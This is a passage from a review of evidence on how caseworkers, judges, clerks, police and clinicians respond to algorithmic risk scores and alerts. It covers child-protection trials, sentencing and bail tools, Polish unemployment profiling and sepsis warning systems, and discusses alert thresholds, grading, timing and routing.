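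Knowing the tool's inputs may have been essential. A worker who wrongly thinks that a score already reflects today's allegation has less reason to examine the allegation again, and staff in Allegheny made similar mistakes about what the tool used. But every team in the Colorado trial received the same training, so the trial can't show how much this knowledge mattered. A trial could test this by giving all teams the score and telling only some of them what it left out.

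Timing might help explain why scores from a similar tool had so little influence in the Douglas County transcripts. Teams there opened the score after discussing the case and reaching a view. In the Colorado trial, teams opened it before their main discussion, when it could still affect which questions they asked.

### Whether teams should have followed the scores more closely

The tool might have protected more children if teams had followed its scores. The trial could not test this directly, because the agency could not legally choose investigations by score alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest predicted risk.

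The researchers used the comparison group, whose teams had no scores. Where the tool would have made the same choice as the team, they already knew the outcome. For children the teams investigated but the tool would not have selected, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the tool. For children only the tool would have selected for investigation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

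Even with this generous treatment, the tool alone did no better than teams that could see its scores. When the assumed benefit of an investigation was realistic, the tool's estimated results were slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that people and the tool together "would outperform" automation, but the estimates support only the weaker claim that there is no sign automation would have done better.

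A second comparison bears more directly on overrides because it covers children who scored 20, the maximum, and whose cases teams closed without an investigation. When teams could not see the scores, these children later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison group's average, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see them. The difference had a p-value of 0.070.

Without the tool, teams seem to have missed some children who would have scored high and who came to serious harm. A team that has a score but never opens it would presumably miss such children too. With the tool, teams still closed cases that scored 20, but those children later had close to average harm, so most of these overrides look reasonable. A rule requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have caught fewer endangered children than the scores alone suggest, and it would have taken investigators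 away from other families.

The evidence is limited because few children score 20, some teams may have closed such cases without looking at the score, and hospital records miss harm that doesn't lead to a hospital visit. An average can also hide a rare disaster, which is what caseworkers fear most when they close a case with a high score.

By disagreeing with the tool, workers may also have protected some families from needless investigations. If the agency had relied on scores alone, it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than its workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to those families' children any further.

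For Black families, by contrast, giving teams the score seems to have reduced investigations. Without scores, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. This gap almost disappeared when teams had scores. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The trial also could not reliably detect whether closing more of these cases led to harm.

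### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

In a second trial, staff did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

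This is the best evidence so far that following high scores can help, which suggests that disregarding them might do harm. But a fall in later reports is hard to interpret when placements rise. Reports could fall because services had made the home safer. They could also fall because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours and teachers might have reported, even if the child is no better off. A rise in placements is not a benefit in itself, because a placement can protect a child from abuse but also separates her from her family.

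The change in placements also makes it harder to check the tool's accuracy later. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021), the planned tool would predict a child's future involvement with child welfare. Placement is a form of involvement, so if staff place more high-scoring children because of their scores, the tool will look more accurate. Its apparent accuracy is then weaker evidence that staff should follow the scores, especially if they already follow them closely.

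Northampton and the Colorado county seem to have benefited in different ways. Northampton's supervisors did more for the children with the highest scores, and later reports fell. In Colorado, teams did not favour high-scoring children, but hospital-recorded harm fell, while later reports did not change significantly. Both trials indicate that access to a score can improve results, but they do not establish how often staff should follow it.

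The third randomised trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, took place in Douglas County, Colorado, and supplied the transcripts of caseworkers' meetings. Eiermann and colleagues describe its overall effects as unexpectedly modest. According to Grimon and Mills, discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to children.

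The pandemic disrupted that trial, and the trial's design also made later outcomes hard to compare. It assigned the score to teams on particular days, not to households, so one report about a family could go to a team without the score in March and another to a team with it in June. If half the teams had the score, a family whose first report went to a team without it would have a 75 percent chance that at least one of two further reports went to a team with it. Most reports concern families the agency has already seen, so many comparison families would later have had a report reviewed with the score. The lack of a clear benefit for children in Douglas County is therefore weak evidence that the tool did not help them.

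### Mornings with a score and afternoons without one

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, from a large county in the western United States. Teams there screened reports in morning and afternoon sessions, but because of a technical limitation, the case-management system could show risk scores only in the morning sessions. The study used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each of them one person on one report.

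They compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose morning teams investigated 50 percent of reports before the tool and 45 percent afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 48 to 47 percent. The morning rate fell by 5 percentage points and the afternoon rate by 1, so the tool's estimated effect would be a fall of 4 points. This estimate is sound only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

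The score's actual effects were modest. Teams that could see it investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often assigned the ones they did accept to a less intrusive kind of assessment. It did not have these effects on higher-risk reports. The effects were strongest in the first months and then faded.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that office routines and workers' discretion limited the tool's influence. Staff may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or learned that it seldom gave them useful information. Workers may also have learned from the scores they saw in the morning and applied those lessons in the afternoon, which would narrow the gap between the sessions even if the tool still influenced everyone.

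The study's data are also weaker than its size suggests. The working paper lacks exact labels for which session handled each report before the tool arrived, so the baseline for its crucial comparison is uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent in places, which is another reason to treat its estimates as provisional. It found that assignments matched predicted risk more closely, but this only measures agreement with the predictions. Its main estimates concern decisions, so the fading effect does not show that children were worse off.

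| Study | Who had the score | Decisions with the score | Later outcomes for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams reviewing randomly chosen households | No more investigations, even of high scorers | Less hospital-recorded harm, but no clear change in new reports or removals |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors, in a randomised evaluation | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Fewer new reports |
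| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | Randomly chosen teams | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases | Too little power to detect effects |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning teams only | Fewer investigations of low-risk reports, fading over time | Not the subject of the main estimates |

Scores affected decisions about high-risk children in some counties and low-risk children in others. Local practice may partly explain the difference. An agency that already investigates nearly every worrying report can do little more in response to high scores, but it may be able to close more low-scoring cases. A single national target for adherence would not account for such differences.

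### The developers' part in the research

These four studies are not fully independent of one another. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, New Zealand, which Rhema Vaithianathan directed, built the tools for Allegheny, Northampton and Douglas counties, as well as the one that Grimon and Mills tested. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning and afternoon study. That study and Grimon and Mills' trial each took place in a large, unnamed western county, possibly the same one, so they may share some families.

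Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, but they describe their trial as part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The centre supplied the scores and the record of which households could have them. The partner responsible for the assignment made a coding error, so for a small subset of children it was random only among families with the same number of siblings. The researchers adjusted for this.

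A developer's involvement is a reason to check a study closely, but it does not make the results false. Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance, received funding from a centre at Princeton University, and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have when they built the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan reported small, fading effects, which do little to promote a tool.

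The common developer mainly limits how widely the findings apply. The centre's tools in these trials came with staff training and left the final decision to people. The results provide little evidence about a tool like the one in Illinois, which came from other suppliers and sent caseworkers alarming percentages. Caseworkers do not harm children by ignoring alerts from a tool that cannot identify those in danger.

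The Douglas County research was more independent of the tool's developer. Eiermann and colleagues state that none of them took part in building the tool, and three of them ran the randomised trial there. The trial's design could have detected only a large benefit to children, so its modest results do not establish that benefits appear only when developers are closely involved. Independent researchers still need to repeat the trial, assigning each household once and following it through hospital records.

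## Whether public officials more often ignore advice or defer to it

In other public services, critics of algorithms usually worry more that officials will defer to a tool than that they will ignore it. They fear that officials will accept a computer's answer because it looks objective or because agreeing is easier, and will let through mistakes they were supposed to catch. Research on alerts starts from the opposite concern, that professionals ignore them. There is evidence of both problems in courts, job centres and police forces, though some of the officials who seemed to defer had little choice.

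### Risk scores in American courts

American judges can usually reject a risk score, so a judge who follows one probably does so willingly. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory for people awaiting trial, but judges could still override them. The Intercept (2020), citing a study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

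The judges appear to have neglected the scores, perhaps because they complied less with a new law over time rather than because they lost faith in the scores. This would count as disuse only if following the scores would have led to better decisions, and a fall in releases doesn't show that.

More detailed evidence comes from Virginia. In July 2002 the state introduced a tool for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and faced jail or prison under its sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as age, employment and earlier convictions. If the total fell below a cutoff, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend diversion, which meant probation or a shorter jail term. The cutoff was originally set to pick out the lowest-risk quarter.

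Judges followed this recommendation in 44 percent of cases, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2019). But the tool didn't cause all of those diversions, since judges also diverted about 27 percent of the defendants it had not recommended. To isolate its effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had nearly the same scores but were not recommended for diversion. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced sentencing, even though judges did not follow it in most cases.

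Judges also seem to have been influenced by an empty box, which meant only that the defendant was outside the lowest-risk group. The tool was meant only to spare low-risk people from jail or prison, yet the overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants did not fall. Sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to sentence more harshly. A count of overrides would miss this deference, because the tool never recommended a longer sentence.

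Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often diverted young defendants despite high scores. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the nine added for five or more previous spells in adult jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 percentage points.

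A judge who spares a 20-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think his age makes him less to blame. Her decision then reflects a different aim rather than a poor prediction. Researchers can partly separate the two by comparing judges and tools at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, while the tool recommends releasing 70. If her 80 commit as many offences as the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have, she predicts risk as well as the tool but prefers to release more people. If they commit more, her choices were less accurate than the tool's as predictions of risk. The comparison is difficult because researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

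Use of the tool in Virginia appeared to decline over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find it useful. They found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years. In the version published in 2024, they again found no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

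The tool's weak predictions may have contributed. Even under ideal conditions, they explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. A tool that explains so little can still be useful. If half of the defendants have a 10 percent chance of reoffending and the other half a 20 percent chance, knowing which half each person belongs to explains only about 2 percent of the variation, even though one group is twice as risky as the other. It is less clear whether the score told judges anything they couldn't already see from a defendant's age and record.

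Lack of explanation can't account for much of the disregard in Virginia, because the tool was a simple checklist and judges received the worksheets used to calculate the score. But they received no figure for the chance that a defendant with a given score would reoffend, so they couldn't see how accurate the tool was.

Officials sometimes neglected the tool before a judge saw any score. Only about 70 percent of apparently eligible defendants were assessed. Some of the others were not really eligible, despite appearing so in the researchers' data, but officials also skipped assessments, especially when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors had a large say in the sentences that Stevenson and Doleac, for brevity, describe as the judges' decisions.

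### Computer-assigned profiles in Polish job centres

Officials seem to have deferred more often in the Polish job centres that used software to profile unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Staff interviewed each person, and the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, the total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

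The designers meant the profile as advice and left the final decision to the clerk, but many clerks treated the computer's answer as final. Others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

Many of the clerks who accepted profiles may not have trusted them. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 percent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These figures describe job centres rather than individual clerks, but they show that an office could keep using a tool it considered useless, which in Lee and See's terms is reliance without trust.

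Officials defer partly because disagreeing takes more work and invites scrutiny. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that staff could change a profile, but the software recorded the change and they were expected to type a justification. Accepting the profile required neither. A clerk might therefore leave a profile she doubted because people were queuing outside her door or because she expected her manager to question the change. Training staff to be more sceptical of computers would achieve little, because they are already sceptical.

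*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, criticises research on human oversight for focusing on mental limitations that make people rely too much on automation. It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also affect how well frontline staff can supervise a tool.

An official count of changed profiles would be a poor measure of how often clerks disagreed with the computer. Clerks entered the interview data themselves, so one who wanted a different profile could in principle record the answers differently instead of using the override, and the log would show agreement.

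Any clerks in Poland who deferred to the profiling tool were relying on a bad one. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, that the designers had misapplied a statistical model from psychology, and that they had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. A clerk who accepted every profile misused the tool and passed these faults on to the people she was supposed to help, but much of the responsibility belongs to those who designed the system and made it awkward to correct.

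The government eventually scrapped the system, but that isn't evidence that staff ignored it. Unemployed people had challenged their profiles under administrative law, and Poland's Human Rights Commissioner had taken the matter to the Constitutional Court. The commissioner mainly objected that parliament had left the government to decide what data the tool could use, instead of specifying this in law. That objection would have applied even if the tool had been accurate and clerks had thought highly of it.

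### British councils and alerts in adult social care

Evidence about how staff respond is much harder to find for British councils that have bought predictive systems, and for the monitoring alerts used in adult social care. Contracts and managers' praise do not show what a social worker did when a flag appeared on her screen, so they are not evidence of either neglect or deference. Cancelling a system is not clear evidence either, because a council may do so over its cost, legal position or data as well as its effect on staff.

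Logs of care alerts can mislead in the same way as logs of hospital alarms. If a sensor reports that an elderly man has not left his bedroom, a care worker may phone him and close the alert without a visit. To distinguish this from neglect, a service would have to record calls as well as visits, and what later happened to people whose alerts it closed.

### The effort of disagreeing

Virginia's rules provide a rough test of whether effort affects how often officials go against a tool. Judges could ignore a recommendation for diversion and give an ordinary sentence within the guidelines without writing anything, but if they diverted a defendant without a recommendation, they had to justify it in writing because it departed from the guidelines.

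| What the tool recommended | How a judge could go against it | Written reasons required | Share of cases in which judges did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Give an ordinary guideline sentence | No | 56% |
| No diversion | Divert the defendant anyway | Yes | About 27% |

Judges went against the tool about twice as often when doing so took no extra work. The paperwork probably explains only part of this difference. The two groups had different risks, and a ticked box may not have been enough to change the mind of a judge who already meant to send someone to jail. Still, the same judges using the same tool disagreed with it much more often in one group than in the other, and a single override rate for the whole system would have hidden that.

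The written reasons had more force because the state tracked them. Virginia's Sentencing Commission monitored how often judges complied with the guidelines, and from 2009 the legislature formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. A judge who refused to divert a low-risk defendant still counted as complying. If the state wanted more diversion, it should have required written reasons for that refusal instead.

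An official's independence also matters. In one group of American criminal cases, judges overrode only 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant but more than half of recommendations to detain one. Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants, almost never overrode their own tool's recommendations to detain. Both groups had the authority to disagree, but judges work in a legal tradition of independent judgement, while ICE officers work under superiors who may have chosen the tool to carry out their policy. The officers may therefore have been deferring to their employer more than to the software.

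Defaults work in a similar way. A busy clerk will tend to follow a profile that takes effect unless somebody changes it, as in Poland, while a busy nurse will tend to neglect an alert that somebody has to open and act on. The clerk and the nurse may have the same opinion of computers and be equally short of time, and differ only in what happens when they do nothing. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the literature on alerts and the criticism of public-sector algorithms, since the literature on alerts is mostly about tools that add work and the criticism is often about tools that save it.

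### Who takes the blame

Officials also consider how a decision will look if it goes wrong. Virginia's second tool, for people convicted of sexual offences, could only make the guidelines harsher. A score above one of three cutoffs raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Defendants just above the first cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it, so judges were taking the score into account.

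Yet after the tool arrived, average sentences for rape fell by roughly 24 percent and the chance of incarceration by five percentage points. One explanation, which several judges offered Stevenson and Doleac, is that a low score helps a judge defend her leniency if the offender commits another crime. She may face a public outcry in that case, while few people notice when she jails someone who would have done no harm. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

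Judges may instead have learned from the scores that sexual offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. This explanation is less convincing, because the tool only ranked defendants against one another and gave no reoffending rates. But sexual offences made up only about 3 percent of the cases, and the evidence for the protective effect of a low score comes mainly from judges' own accounts.

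Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar pattern in bail decisions. Judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation itself. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they did so by reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

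This does not fit well with what happened in Kentucky, where much of the early rise in releases disappeared even though lenient recommendations should have kept protecting judges. The protection may matter only to judges who are already undecided, or it may weaken once the public stops seeing the tool as new and authoritative. Neither explanation has much direct support.

Fear of blame therefore makes officials choose whatever they could best defend afterwards, which isn't always what the tool recommends. That can mean following a high score in child protection and a low one in a courtroom. An official with no inquiry or press coverage to fear, such as a clerk who puts somebody in the wrong profile, has less reason to check the computer's answer.

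### Advice that confirms what officials already think

Officials may also follow advice when they agree with it and ignore it when they don't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call one harmful form of this *selective adherence*, in which decision-makers follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with ordinary citizens in a setting where citizens can make such decisions. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

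Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results in a case over childcare benefits. This is plausible, but civil servants also differ from ordinary citizens in training and experience, so the scandal may not be the reason.

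The experiments suggest that people don't trust a computer simply because it is a computer. But because they compared the computer with a human expert, they can't rule out that participants gave both advisers more weight than they deserved. Unlike Polish clerks, participants also didn't have to type a justification for disagreeing.

Real sentencing shows signs of selective adherence. Virginia's judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did increase in the courts where judges responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges used their discretion unequally.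 Judges would not have removed the effect of the higher scores by deferring more to the tool, and they might have treated defendants more unequally if they had used more discretion.

Police officers show a more general preference for advice they agree with. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic but fictional predictive-policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no detectable effect on trust.

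According to Selten and colleagues, officers who don't trust a tool blindly may catch its mistakes, but they may also reject advice that would have corrected their own. In the extreme case, an officer who accepts advice only when she already agrees with it makes the same decisions she would have made without the tool. Suppose such an officer and a tool are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 58 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A manager who saw that she had accepted 58 percent of the tool's recommendations might think she was using it selectively and well, even though it had changed none of her decisions.

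The failure to find an effect of explanations is less conclusive. The experiment appears to have involved 124 officers. If half of them saw explanations, it would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was about half a standard deviation or larger, so it could easily have missed a smaller gain in trust.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested how text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive-policing system's output affected the trust and decisions of retired police officers and lay people. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations helped participants develop appropriate trust.

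Experiments with other kinds of advice have had similar results, but this one carries more weight here because the retired officers knew the work. It also suggests that professional experience doesn't protect people from persuasive explanations. If an agency's predictions come from biased records of past policing, an explanation that raises officers' trust without improving their decisions could lead them to follow predictions they were right to ignore.

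## What makes appropriate reliance more likely in working services

As well as changing the explanations that staff see, a service can decide how many alerts they get, who receives them and when, and whether anyone later finds out which were right. Hospitals have tried several of these changes with software that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. A good warning could be valuable because early treatment can save lives and doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

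### Two sepsis systems

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of patients with an alert had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

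The alerts added even less than this suggests, because doctors were already giving timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model correctly flagged. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. Under the checking rule, that figure is the more important one. The problem arose partly because Epic had developed the model by treating sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

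Wong and colleagues' abstract gives no figure for how often clinicians responded to the alerts. If clinicians ignored many of them, they had a good reason unrelated to explanations.

Clinicians responded far more often to alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed, than users of most such systems do. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years, and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts. The paper puts the response rate for most such systems at 6 to 45 percent, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff.

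| System | Encounters with an alert | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were true | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 18% | 33% | 12% | No figure given |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 7% | 82% | Clinicians confirmed 38% of those they evaluated | Evaluated 89%, and 73% within three hours |

Clinicians evaluated an alert by recording whether the patient had sepsis, so the 89 percent measures how often they considered alerts, not how often they followed them. They kept evaluating new alerts even though they did not confirm 62 percent of those they evaluated.

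Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals to find out why. None fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits. They didn't think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had watched it work, because colleagues recommended it, and because they could question its designers and have its sensitivity adjusted. It had also replaced an older alert that one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test. The interviews count against the idea that professionals won't use an alert without a reason for each case, though they cover only a few people at a hospital where the system had succeeded, and people can be wrong about what influences them.

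### Why quick responses and lower mortality may be confounded

Adams and colleagues (2022) examined whether TREWS patients did better when clinicians responded quickly. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Bayesian Health, the company behind the commercial system, puts the difference at 18 percent, Healthcare Dive reports.

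The difference could arise even if quick confirmation saved no lives. Suppose 600 patients have clear symptoms and a 10 percent risk of death, while 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20 percent risk. Suppose also that doctors quickly confirm 80 percent of the alerts for the clear cases and 40 percent for the confusing ones.

| Invented example | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed quickly | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
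| Alert not confirmed quickly | 360 | 60 | 16.7% |

In this example, mortality is a quarter lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly, even though confirmation has no effect. Staffing could have a similar influence, since a ward with a doctor to spare will answer alerts sooner and probably give better care in other ways. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, but adjustment can remove only differences that hospital records capture.

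Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing all patients whose clinicians could receive an alert with all patients whose clinicians could not. The same systematic review describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. They also raised the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai hospital, alerts increased the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

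Sepsis alerts can speed up treatment, but the evidence that they save lives is still mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review of research related to nursing, describes a randomised study by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found lower mortality with sepsis monitoring, and another by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. It also describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues of a different machine-learning tool. Mortality appeared to fall after that tool was introduced, but when the researchers allowed for changes in a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

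### What the revised models have changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. At thresholds that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the old version's. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

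This is a clear improvement, but at least three in four alerts were still false at most sites, and the study was not designed to measure whether patients did better. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the American medical-device regulator cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis software, the successor to TREWS, on 30 April 2026. The regulator found it "substantially equivalent", meaning comparable in safety and effectiveness to a device already on the market. This is a lower standard than showing that the software reduces deaths.

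### Setting the threshold by the time staff have

A service can set the alert threshold so that the tool raises about as many alerts as staff have time to check. Checking all 1,140 alerts from the invented screening tool described earlier would take 570 hours. A team with only 140 hours would leave most of them unchecked, and may skip some it should have checked. With the higher threshold, the tool raises 267 alerts, which the team can check in about 134 hours.

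The tool now misses 40 true cases that it previously flagged. A manager should therefore treat the limit on staff time as a decision too, since the harm in those cases might outweigh the cost of another reviewer.

A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, and a hospital that copied another's setting could easily overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss most cases. In the 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues, the score threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Even with thresholds set locally to catch that share, the reported rates imply that the model would flag about 19 percent of encounters in Michigan but 5 percent at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

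Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient for a set period. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts. But the remaining alerts were no more accurate, and a patient who gets worse during the silence will not trigger a new one.

### Alerts that state how likely they are to be true

When all alerts look alike, staff can't prioritize the ones most likely to be true. A graded alert shows how likely the condition is, such as red for high likelihood and amber for low. If the invented tool used its higher threshold for red and its lower one for amber, 45 percent of red alerts and just under 5 percent of amber alerts would be true.

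| Alerts checked | Checks | True cases caught | Net gain if a catch is worth 20 checks | Net gain if a catch is worth 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and amber | 1,140 | 160 | 2,060 | −340 |
| Red only | 267 | 120 | 2,133 | 333 |
| Amber only | 873 | 40 | −73 | −673 |

If catching one real case justifies the time spent on five checks, grading the alerts turns a tool that wastes time into a useful one. Raising a single threshold would produce the same gain, but grading keeps the amber cases available for a quicker check, such as a glance at the file on a quiet day.

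Experiments support grading alerts less strongly than the arithmetic does. Wickens and Colcombe gave some student pilots three-level alerts and found no benefit over two-level ones. The Douglas County teams had a removal rate beside each score but discussed only the scores. Grades probably help most when each one calls for a different action. A label should also give the local figure ("about 45 in 100 alerts like this are true"), and somebody has to update it when the tool or the population changes.

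### When to show the alert

An early alert leaves more time to act, but staff may not yet be able to confirm it. After feedback from clinicians, TREWS's designers held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this probably contributed to trust, because clinicians could confirm an alert at the bedside.

Laboratory work also suggests that people treat alarms more selectively when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own experiments with alarms that were true at least half the time. No more than 12 percent of participants adopted an all-or-nothing response when they could check the alarms, compared with up to 52 percent when they couldn't.

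*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality, so waiting to send an alert could harm patients. But an alert saves time only if staff act on it. If staff act on half of the alerts that arrive four hours early, they gain an average of two hours per patient, compared with 2.7 hours if they act on nine in ten alerts that arrive three hours early. A service would need to measure its own response rates to know whether waiting is worthwhile.

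When a score informs a decision staff already have to make, the service can show it before or after they form their own view. Deciding first can protect staff from the tool's errors, but it can also make their own errors harder to correct. Teams in the two Colorado trials opened the score at different points, but the counties also differed in other ways, and nobody has randomly varied the order in team meetings like these.

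A sensible compromise is for each worker to note a brief first view, then see the score, then discuss the case. This takes a minute or two and gives the service a record of the worker's view before the tool could influence it. It doesn't work for alerts about patients nobody is currently assessing, because those alerts are meant to prompt a first look.

### Who should receive the alert

In Illinois, Eckerd Connects recommended that trained reviewers see the scores before frontline caseworkers. This can work because reviewers have time set aside for alerts and see enough of them to learn which kinds are usually false. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the invented tool's 1,140 alerts and dismisses 800 false ones, but also 10 true ones. Frontline staff receive the other 330, of which 45 percent are true. The review takes 95 hours and saves 405 hours of frontline checks.

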